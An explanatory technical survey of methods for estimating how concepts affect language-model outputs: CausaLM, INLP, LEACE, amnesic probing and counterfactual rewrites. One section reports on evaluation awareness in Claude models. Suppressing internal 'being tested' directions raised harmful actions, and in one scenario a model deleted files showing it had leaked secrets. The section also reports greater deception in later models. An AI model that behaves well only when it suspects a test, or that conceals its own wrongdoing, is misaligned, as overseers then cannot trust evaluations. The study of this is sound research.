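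Each small classifier learns to make as few errors as possible. BERT learns to help with the original tasks and the control concept, but because of the minus sign it also learns to make the treated concept hard to predict. The program does this by reversing the training signal from the treated-concept classifier before passing it back to BERT. The number $\lambda$, which was 1 in all the experiments, sets the strength of the reversed signal.

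When gender is the treated concept, race is the control, and vice versa. When adjectives are the treated concept, the program hides all the adjectives and an equal number of other words, and a small classifier predicts which of the hidden words are adjectives. The control task is to label the part of speech of every word that isn't an adjective.

The researchers then train a new sentiment or mood classifier on the altered BERT and run it on the test texts alongside the original classifier. For each text they add up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, then average these sums over all texts. The method requires access to the model's weights. Even without any forgetting, the two separately trained classifiers would disagree a little on many texts, and these disagreements add to the estimate because absolute differences can't be negative.

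### The results

The observed difference, or CONEXP, is short for conditional expectation. It comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, who used it as a baseline. Write $p_i$ for the classifier's list of probabilities for text $i$, and $\|\cdot\|$ for the sum of the absolute values in a list. With $n_1$ texts that have the concept and $n_0$ that don't, CausaLM's version is

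$$\text{CONEXP} = \Big\| \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,C=1} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,C=0} p_i \Big\|.$$

The table also includes INLP, which repeatedly removes directions in the representation that a linear classifier can use to predict the concept. INLP has no control concept.

| Concept | Planted correlation | Reference effect | CausaLM | Observed difference | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | |
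| | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | |
| | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

The scale runs from 0 to 2. With two labels, the probability of one rises by as much as the other falls, so 0.397 means that deleting the adjectives changed the probability of "positive" by about 0.2 on average, up or down.

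CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the reference effect. That error is small relative to the large effects, but for the smallest effect the estimate (0.046) is more than three times the reference (0.014). The observed difference is below the reference effect in seven of the nine rows and above it in the other two.

The reference effects show how much the classifiers picked up from the planted correlation. The gentle versions made little difference. The aggressive version raised the effect of adjectives by 60% compared with the balanced one, and the effect of race about 25-fold. Some of the increase for adjectives could be due to the aggressive version having only about half as many training reviews.

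Even in the balanced data, swapping the gender has an effect of 0.086, six times that of swapping the race. Feder and colleagues infer that BERT already contained information about gender that influences mood prediction. However, the gender swap changes pronouns as well as the name. Both swaps also replace one name with another, which might change a classifier's output even if the new name suggested the same gender and race. Replacing Sara with another name from the same list would measure this effect.

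The reference effect for adjectives has a similar weakness, since deletion can leave ungrammatical text, as Feder and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changes that cancel

It is tempting to read the gap between 0.397 and 0.01 as the error that confounding causes. But the two numbers measure different things. If $p_i'$ is the list of probabilities for the edited version of text $i$, the reference effect is

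$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|p_i - p_i'\|.$$

This formula takes absolute values for each text and then averages, while CONEXP averages within each group of texts and then takes absolute values. Suppose that there are only two reviews:

| | Probability of "positive" with adjectives | Without adjectives | Sum of absolute changes over both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
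| Unfavourable review | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The reference effect is 0.8. If the corpus also contains reviews without adjectives, and these also score 0.5, the observed difference is 0. This example has no confounder. The deletions move the two scores in opposite directions, and the changes cancel in the group means.

In general, an average of signed changes can't be larger than the average of their sizes:

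$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - p_i')\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|p_i - p_i'\|$$

Without confounding, the observed difference equals the left side, apart from sampling error, so it can fall far below the reference effect through cancellation alone. This probably happened in the balanced review data, where half the reviews are positive and half negative. Deleting "lovely" from a favourable review should lower its score, and deleting "terrible" from an unfavourable one should raise it. The gap of 0.387 in that row combines the effects of cancellation and confounding. Separating them would require the signed average, which the results tables don't include.

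CausaLM defines causal effects as absolute values of averages, which would also be 0 for the two reviews. But the formulas for the reported reference effects and CausaLM's estimates take absolute values before averaging. The observed differences are not measured this way, so some of the advantage of CausaLM's estimates comes from sharing a measure with the reference effects.

An observed difference above the reference effect would be better evidence of confounding, because cancellation can't produce it. The table has two such rows, both for race, and neither is convincing. In the balanced row, the paper prints a difference of 0.08 with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.014, whose lower end is above its upper end. If 0.08 and 0.02 are misprints for 0.008 and 0.002, the interval makes sense and the observed difference is below the reference effect of 0.014, although the paper's text counts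 this row as an overestimate. In the gentle row, the confidence intervals for the observed difference (0.028 to 0.07) and the reference effect (0.024 to 0.03) overlap slightly.

Similar averages also don't show that CausaLM's estimates are accurate for individual texts. It could find large changes in one half of the reviews when the adjectives really matter in the other half, and the averages would still agree. *CEBaB* (2022) measured the error text by text on restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, and CausaLM did worse than a simple baseline.

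### When observation overstates the effect

Goyal and colleagues had found a clearer case of confounding in images. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and planted a correlation between a bar's orientation and its colour, red or green. They could recolour any bar without changing anything else. Both columns below are signed averages of the same probability, so they can be compared directly.

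| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The observed difference is too high in every row. In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, but it gives red bars a higher average probability of being horizontal because more red bars are horizontal. The size of the difference is also predictable. If both kinds of bar are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier has an observed difference of 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.98 for the last row.

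Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of bathrooms and showers, some of which had an object pasted in. When the object was in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, adding it had an effect of 0.13, while the observed difference was 0.23. They chose two scenes that are easy to confuse because the classifiers learned to ignore the object when the scenes were more distinct.

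By this reasoning, some of CausaLM's observed differences are surprisingly small. In the aggressive review data, reviews with a high share of adjectives are mostly positive, so a reasonably accurate classifier should give them much higher scores than the rest. The reported difference is only 0.126 on a scale up to 2, possibly because the formula compares reviews that have adjectives with reviews that have none, while the planted correlation is with the share of adjectives.

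That can't explain the results for gender, which compare the same two groups that the researchers correlated with the moods. If the test sentences have the planted correlation, the observed difference should be larger in the aggressive version than in the gentle one, but it falls from 0.076 to 0.057. The reference effect nearly doubles, from 0.113 to 0.210, so the observed difference for gender shrinks even though the classifier's reliance on gender grows.

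A second observational measure compares the share of correct predictions with and without the concept, separately for each true label. Because it holds the label fixed, it should be less affected by the planted correlation. For adjectives, it was 0.057, 0.074 and 0.012 in the three versions, with the lowest value in the version that had the highest reference effect.

### Did the model forget the right concept?

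INLP's estimates are far above the reference effects, most of all for race. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP removes information about other concepts along with the treated one, because it has no control concept to preserve them. They also used a different classifier for INLP, a logistic regression on a single BERT vector, while the original classifier uses BERT's representations of all the words. The two classifiers would disagree on many sentences even if INLP removed nothing. This may be why the INLP estimates for race hardly change, from 0.591 to 0.650, while the reference effect rises from 0.014 to 0.345.

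To check whether the treated concept had been removed from the altered BERT, Feder and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it from the model's representation. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance for gender and adjectives, and somewhat better for race. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The researchers treat this test as a sanity check, since a classifier's failure to predict a concept doesn't prove that the information is gone.

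Theory also gives reason for caution. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves, for a simplified setting, that adversarial training can favor a representation other than the desired one when the concept helps to predict the main task's label. Feder and colleagues reduce this conflict by finishing the adversarial step before training the sentiment or mood classifier. But BERT is still being trained to fill in hidden words during that step, and gender helps it choose between "he" and "she".

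The researchers also tested how the forgetting affected accuracy. They took the classifiers trained on the aggressive data and tested them on balanced data, where the planted correlation no longer helps. For comparison, they gave a third BERT extra training on the same texts without the adversarial step.

| Concept | Original BERT | Extra training only | Treated concept forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
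| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topic | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Forgetting the concept raised accuracy in every case, while the extra training alone lowered it slightly. The original classifiers had therefore relied on the planted correlations to some extent, and the adversarial step reduced that reliance. This evidence doesn't depend on the choice between signed and unsigned changes.

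The topic of a review has no reference effect, because deleting a topic would mean rewriting the whole text. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary into 50 topics, then made BERT forget the one most typical of film reviews. In the aggressive version, the estimated effect was 0.605 on film reviews and 0.267 on reviews of kitchen appliances. A larger effect on film reviews is expected, but it doesn't show that either number is correct. Preserving a second control topic changed the estimates for film reviews by less than 0.02.

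### Choosing the causal graph

The researcher chooses the control concept based on a causal graph, which has to be assumed. Feder and colleagues controlled how the template sentences were generated and could rule out other confounders, but they could do neither for the reviews. There they preserved the other parts of speech, but adjectives may also occur together with a certain tone or kind of product.

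In some causal graphs, a concept's effect is hard to estimate. Suppose that a patient's anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts influence a doctor's recommendation, which determines what the doctor writes in a note. A classifier then reads the note and decides whether the patient should stay in hospital. Removing depression would also change the recommendation, and CausaLM can't fully preserve the recommendation while removing one of its causes. It would therefore measure the direct effect of depression together with its effect through the recommendation. If depression is the only cause of the recommendation, Feder and colleagues say that neither effect can be estimated.

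CausaLM is also limited to estimating the effect of removing a concept. The reference effects for gender and race come from switching the concept to another value, and Feder and colleagues call this mismatch a limitation even though the estimates are close to the reference effects. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that when a person's race is deleted from a question, a current language model may still infer it from the name. If the question states a different race instead, the model may use the stated one, so replacement is less vulnerable to this problem.

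### Known answers for newer models

All of CausaLM's results come from BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, and the gender and race results come from template sentences with a median length of 14 words. Toker and colleagues applied the same idea to texts of more than 300 words and to five models, including GPT-4o. They ranked concepts by importance by averaging the signed changes before taking absolute values. To measure a model's sensitivity to a concept, they added up the absolute changes for each text.

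One of their datasets contains artificial interviews with nurses about their jobs, and the model predicts how likely each nurse is to experience violence at work. Because the researchers wrote the causal model, they also know how strongly each concept affects the outcome itself.

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on the outcome | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the interviews | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
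| Llama-3.1, instructions only | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |

Toker and colleagues think Llama and GPT-4o react less to such concepts because their developers trained them to. A simpler explanation would be that neither model had seen the interviews with their outcomes, so neither could learn the invented relationships. GPT-4o is an exception on race, where its sensitivity is higher than the true effect and the highest of the five models.

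The researchers also used the known answers to test eight methods for estimating a concept's effect. The best one uses the most similar text in which the concept has the other value, with similarity measured by a small language model trained on the same labels. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, with 0.16 for DeBERTa, a classifier trained on the artificial texts, and 0.48 for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that texts with similar representations in a model trained on these labels also have similar representations in DeBERTa, but not necessarily in GPT-4o.

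## Removing a concept from a model's internal representation

CausaLM retrains a language model until a concept is hard to read from its representations. Researchers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and edit a representation partway through the computation, which then continues from the edited version. This doesn't require rewriting the text, so it is useful for concepts that no single word expresses.

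### Readable and used

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's representation as input and predicts whether a concept is present in the text. If the probe does well, the representation contains information about the concept. Observing this information doesn't show that the model's output depends on it. For example, a network that reads "We saw the parade and the noodles were superb" may well represent the festival, because it has processed "parade", and still base its score on "superb" alone. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which probes succeeded on labels with no linguistic meaning and models represented properties that their task didn't require.

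Elazar and colleagues test whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept from the model's representation and measuring how the output changes. If the model gets worse at its task, it was using the concept, provided that the edit removed the concept and nothing else. Most of the dispute about the method concerns that condition.

### Projecting out a direction

A linear probe gives each number in the representation a weight. For a representation $h$ and weights $w$, the probe's reading is $w \cdot h$, the sum of the products, and the sign of the reading decides the prediction. The simplest way to disable the probe is to subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

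$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The reading $w \cdot h'$ is then zero for every text.

For example, if a representation has only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and a probe for festival week has weights $w = (1, 0)$, the probe's reading is 3 and the projection leaves $h' = (0, 4)$. If the review classifier measures praise along a different direction, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, the projection lowers its reading from $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.8$ to $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$. Erasing festival week halves the measured praise because the two directions overlap.

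This can happen even if the classifier's reading had nothing to do with the festival. Suppose that the network builds its representation from a festival signal $f$, which is 5 in festival week and −5 otherwise, and an unrelated praise signal $p$ that averages zero:

$$h = f \cdot (0.6, -0.8) + p \cdot (0, 1)$$

With $f = 5$ and $p = 8$, this gives $(3, 4)$. The reading along $w$ is $0.6f$ and the reading along $v$ is $0.6p$, so each depends on only one concept. The projection changes the representation to $(0,\ p - 0.8f)$ and the reading along $v$ to $0.6p - 0.48f$, so the output of a classifier that uses this reading now depends on the festival as well.

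The festival can also still be partly read from the second number. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found in *Null It Out* that one projection is rarely enough in practice either, because several directions can carry information about the same concept. Their method, INLP, trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no new probe beats guessing the most common value. In the two-number example, the second round leaves $(0, 0)$, which also removes the praise. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they lose only part of their other information.

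Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on lists of numbers that represent single words. At first, a linear probe could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection prevents linear probes from separating the words about as well as the 35 rounds do, and changes the words' other relationships less.

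### Erasing with one formula

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for linear erasure. No linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess if and only if the mean representation is the same for every value of the concept. The standard training losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if each text's representation were replaced by the mean for texts with the same concept value. If those means are identical, the probe would then make the same prediction for every text, so it can't beat a constant guess.

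Of all the linear edits that meet this condition, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the representations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. $P$ keeps only the directions that vary together with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original representation.

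In the example, the mean is $(3, -4)$ in festival week and $(-3, 4)$ otherwise. LEACE subtracts $(3, -4)$ from $(3, 4)$, which gives $(0, 8)$. This removes the festival signal and leaves the reading along $v$ at 4.8.

The result is this clean only because festival week and praise are unrelated in the example. In the restaurant reviews they are correlated, so making the two means equal would also remove some of the praise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main eraser but also describes SPLINCE, a newer method that preserves the covariance between the representation and the main task's label.

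Linear erasure also leaves information that a more flexible classifier could recover, and the LEACE researchers suspect that no general method can prevent this without ruining the representation. A bias reduced by erasure can return when the classifier is retrained. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

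### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test how erasing grammatical properties from BERT's final layer affects its word predictions. They erased six properties, one at a time, and tested BERT both with the target word visible in the sentence and with it hidden. Before any erasure, BERT predicts 94% of visible words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had, because almost any damage to a representation can lower accuracy.

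| Property of the word | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common value) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
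| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a probe can detect a concept the model doesn't need. A probe can tell where phrases begin and end, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed from its final layer. Removing it from some middle layers reduced accuracy when the word was hidden, so BERT may use phrase boundaries before the final layer.

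Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with the importance of a property. They report a rank correlation of "8.5", apparently a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. They measure importance by the total loss of accuracy, which depends heavily on how many directions INLP removed. Subtracting the loss caused by removing random directions raises the correlation across the same six properties to about 0.6. Six properties are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence.

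The top row is also weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's representation has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little information. With the word hidden, INLP removed all the information in the representation, and accuracy was 4.67% whether grammatical role or random directions were removed. By the researchers' own rule, that result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical role.

When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech types with the word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to put nouns and verbs where grammatical words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". This would be expected if BERT uses part of speech to recognize that a grammatical word belongs in the gap.

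In a second control, they gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy usually recovered, which suggests that the property itself accounted for much of the damage. The retraining makes the comparison less clean, because the same extra input raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased. They also checked whether later layers could recover an erased property. When they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers while the word was visible to the model, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. The information had survived in some form that the linear probes used for the erasure did not detect.

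The LEACE researchers repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still beat the majority guess. LEACE removed 17 and left nothing for a linear probe to find. With INLP, the largest effect on word prediction came at layer 6. With LEACE, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. (Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the damage from random directions, had also found the peak at layer 11.)

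They then erased part of speech from every layer of several larger models and measured how many bits per byte each model needed to predict text, where lower is better:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech removed with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
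| Prediction from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information, so the difference in their effects comes from damage to something else. *LEACE* notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE's own figures may be too high for the same reason. After the erasure, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of word frequencies does, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information shouldn't do that badly. The random control can't rule out such damage, because the few random directions it removes, out of thousands, carry hardly any information.

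### When the probe learns the wrong thing

INLP finds the directions it removes by training probes, and a probe may rely on features correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features would be enough for the probe to classify perfectly.

Suppose two texts have the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number encodes the concept and the second encodes the answer to the model's main task. A probe that uses only the first number separates them, with each text at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also separates them, with each text at a distance of 1.41. Common training methods favor a wide margin between the texts and the boundary, so they produce the second probe. Projecting out its direction turns (1, 1)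 into (0, 0), which deletes the answer along with the concept. Kumar and colleagues show that, for this to happen, the two numbers need to agree only in the texts closest to the boundary.

To test this, they needed classifiers that did not use the concept, so they trained each one on texts that all had the same value of the concept. This way, the classifier could not learn a connection between the concept and the label. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They then removed the concept with INLP, which should not have affected the classifiers.

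Removing the concept with INLP lowered accuracy even though the classifiers had never used it. On the contradiction task, accuracy dropped to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the label in INLP's training data. On two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, it fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that all three classifiers relied on the concept. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions does little to prevent this error. Random directions seldom line up with the features the model needs for its task, while the directions from a probe that has picked up those features do.

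Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. For one strength of correlation between the two, Kumar and colleagues stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to drop, after seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The reading along $v$ in the two-number example changed in the same way.

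They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that is known to ignore the concept. The same check would be useful for the studies of BERT and LLaMA, but nobody can train a language model that predicts words well and is known to ignore part of speech.

### Removing a concept or setting it to another value

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such edits work. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change whether BERT represents the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, while preserving how it represents the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

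They judged each edit with separate validation probes. These learned from different sentences than the probes that guided the edits, and in those sentences the numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. Completeness measures whether the edit changed the intended concept. If the aim was to make the subject plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards. If the aim was to remove the concept, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5, and

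$$\text{completeness} = 1 - 2\,|\,p - 0.5\,|$$

where $p$ is the probability of "plural". A probe that still says 0.9 therefore gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's answer about the other noun, as a share of the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.9 = 0.67$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either of them is low.

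At each method's best setting, the scores in BERT's final layer were:

| Method | What the method does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
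| INLP | Removes the concept, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it pushes the representation to the other side of the boundary instead of setting the probes' readings to zero. In the earlier example, INLP turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), and AlterRep turns it into something like (−3, 4). The nonlinear methods adjust the representation until a small neural network predicts the new value. These nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

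Canby and colleagues suggest that removal performs poorly because its result has no counterpart in language. Every English noun is either singular or plural, as "boys" is plural in "the boys with the keys," so a representation without number is unlike anything the model or the validation probe was trained on. Masking a word raises the same problem.

The low completeness scores also have a more technical explanation. If a validation probe assigned "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every erased representation, its output would contain no information about the subject, yet completeness would be only 0.1. A probe that still reads the number correctly can get the same score. So the table shows that the probes behave badly on the erased representations, but not necessarily that the information is still there.

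BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before any edit, and almost never after most of the AlterRep edits. Removal methods had smaller and less consistent effects. The test itself accounts for some of that difference. If BERT depends on the subject's number, giving it the wrong number should make it choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, while removing the number should reduce its accuracy only to chance, which is 50%.

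### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Researchers have recently used these edits to study whether AI systems behave well only when they recognise a test. Developers try out new models in invented scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions, such as deleting evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the report published with the model, describes how often Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a scenario looked like a test.

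One way to estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to sort the transcripts by whether the model mentions a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, did this with an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and found that, in at least some cases, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being evaluated. But a crude scenario may both prompt a remark about testing and make the wrongdoing easier to recognise, so awareness and honesty could occur together without the awareness causing the honesty.

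A model's remarks about being tested are also a poor measure of its awareness. In scenarios built by the UK AI Security Institute, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so sorting transcripts by these remarks would put some in the wrong group.

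Anthropic therefore intervened on the representation. Its researchers collected 14 directions that seemed related to the idea of a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations down into many features, each active on only a few texts. The ten include directions for "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers subtracted the representation of "The following is a real scenario" from that of "The following is a fictional scenario".

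They then subtracted a multiple of one direction from the representation at every position in the text. Unlike a projection, this subtraction can push the reading along that direction past zero, so it is closer to setting the concept to "real" than to erasing it. The researchers adjusted the multiple by hand to get a visible effect without making the model incoherent, and excluded garbled answers.

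| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, no change | Harmful actions, no change | Harmful actions with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

In the first row, the model took no harmful action in any of the 100 scenarios, so the rate was zero with and without a mention of a test. Suppressing some directions nevertheless raised the rate. Sorting the ordinary transcripts couldn't have revealed this effect, much as it couldn't reveal the effect of the word "not" in Eisenstein's balanced toy language.

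The effect is small and uncertain. With 9 harmful actions in 100 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%, and 9% was the highest rate among the 14 directions. In the second row, a few percent means one or a few of the 50 scenarios. But suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no harmful actions, so the result isn't due to disturbance alone.

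The random features can't show that the chosen directions represent only the idea of a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might also represent a tendency to behave ethically, but considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. A milder version of the problem seems harder to dismiss, because the feature for fake or suspicious content also makes words like "fraud" more likely. Suppressing it could make the model less wary of wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test.

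In one scenario, the model found emails showing that it had shared company secrets, and it had a chance to delete the files unseen. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction that represents being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without comment. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the model had been aware of being tested without saying so, but adds that the edit may simply have weakened its reasoning.

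Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it reported "modest increases" in certain forms of misaligned behavior, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with the directions suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card came out later in April, than in earlier models.

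In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations of tests and real use appear largely distinguishable, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In its report on Claude Mythos 5 from the same month, Anthropic found significant rates of awareness of being tested and noted that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words.

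## Rewriting a text so that one concept changes

Researchers can also change the text instead of the model. They run the model on the original and on a version in which one concept has a different value, then compare the outputs. A rewrite can change the concept everywhere the text expresses it and still be ordinary text of the kind the model was trained on. But rewriting requires deciding what else in the text would have been different if the concept had been. People, language models and explicit causal models have all produced such versions, and the choice among them affects which explanations of a model look accurate.

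### Reviews edited to flip the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some swapped adjectives or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others turned a statement of fact into an unmet expectation, so that a fictional world that was "fantastic" became one that was "supposed to be fantastic". When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about 26% of the positions that either changed, so a review has many possible counterfactual versions.

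The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews or both:

| Classifier and training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Word counts, 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| BERT, 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |

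The word-count classifier trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had given weight to words like "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), which the workers left in place because they don't express a verdict. This can't explain the whole drop, because a classifier that only counts words also can't identify "supposed to be fantastic" as a complaint. It would have misclassified some of the edited reviews even if it had given "horror" no weight.

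Training on both versions removes the association with "horror". Each review that contains the word is paired with a version that also contains it but has the opposite label, so half of the texts with "horror" are positive. This doesn't require a list of irrelevant words. BERT also did better on other kinds of text after this training, classifying 85.1% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original film reviews.

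On natural language inference, the benefits were smaller. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute this to a lack of variety in the edits. Suppose a premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says the two children are eating something. A worker creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain "two", so that word now looks as uninformative as "horror", although changing it to "three" would also have created a contradiction. Training on such pairs can teach a model to ignore relevant words that the workers left unchanged.

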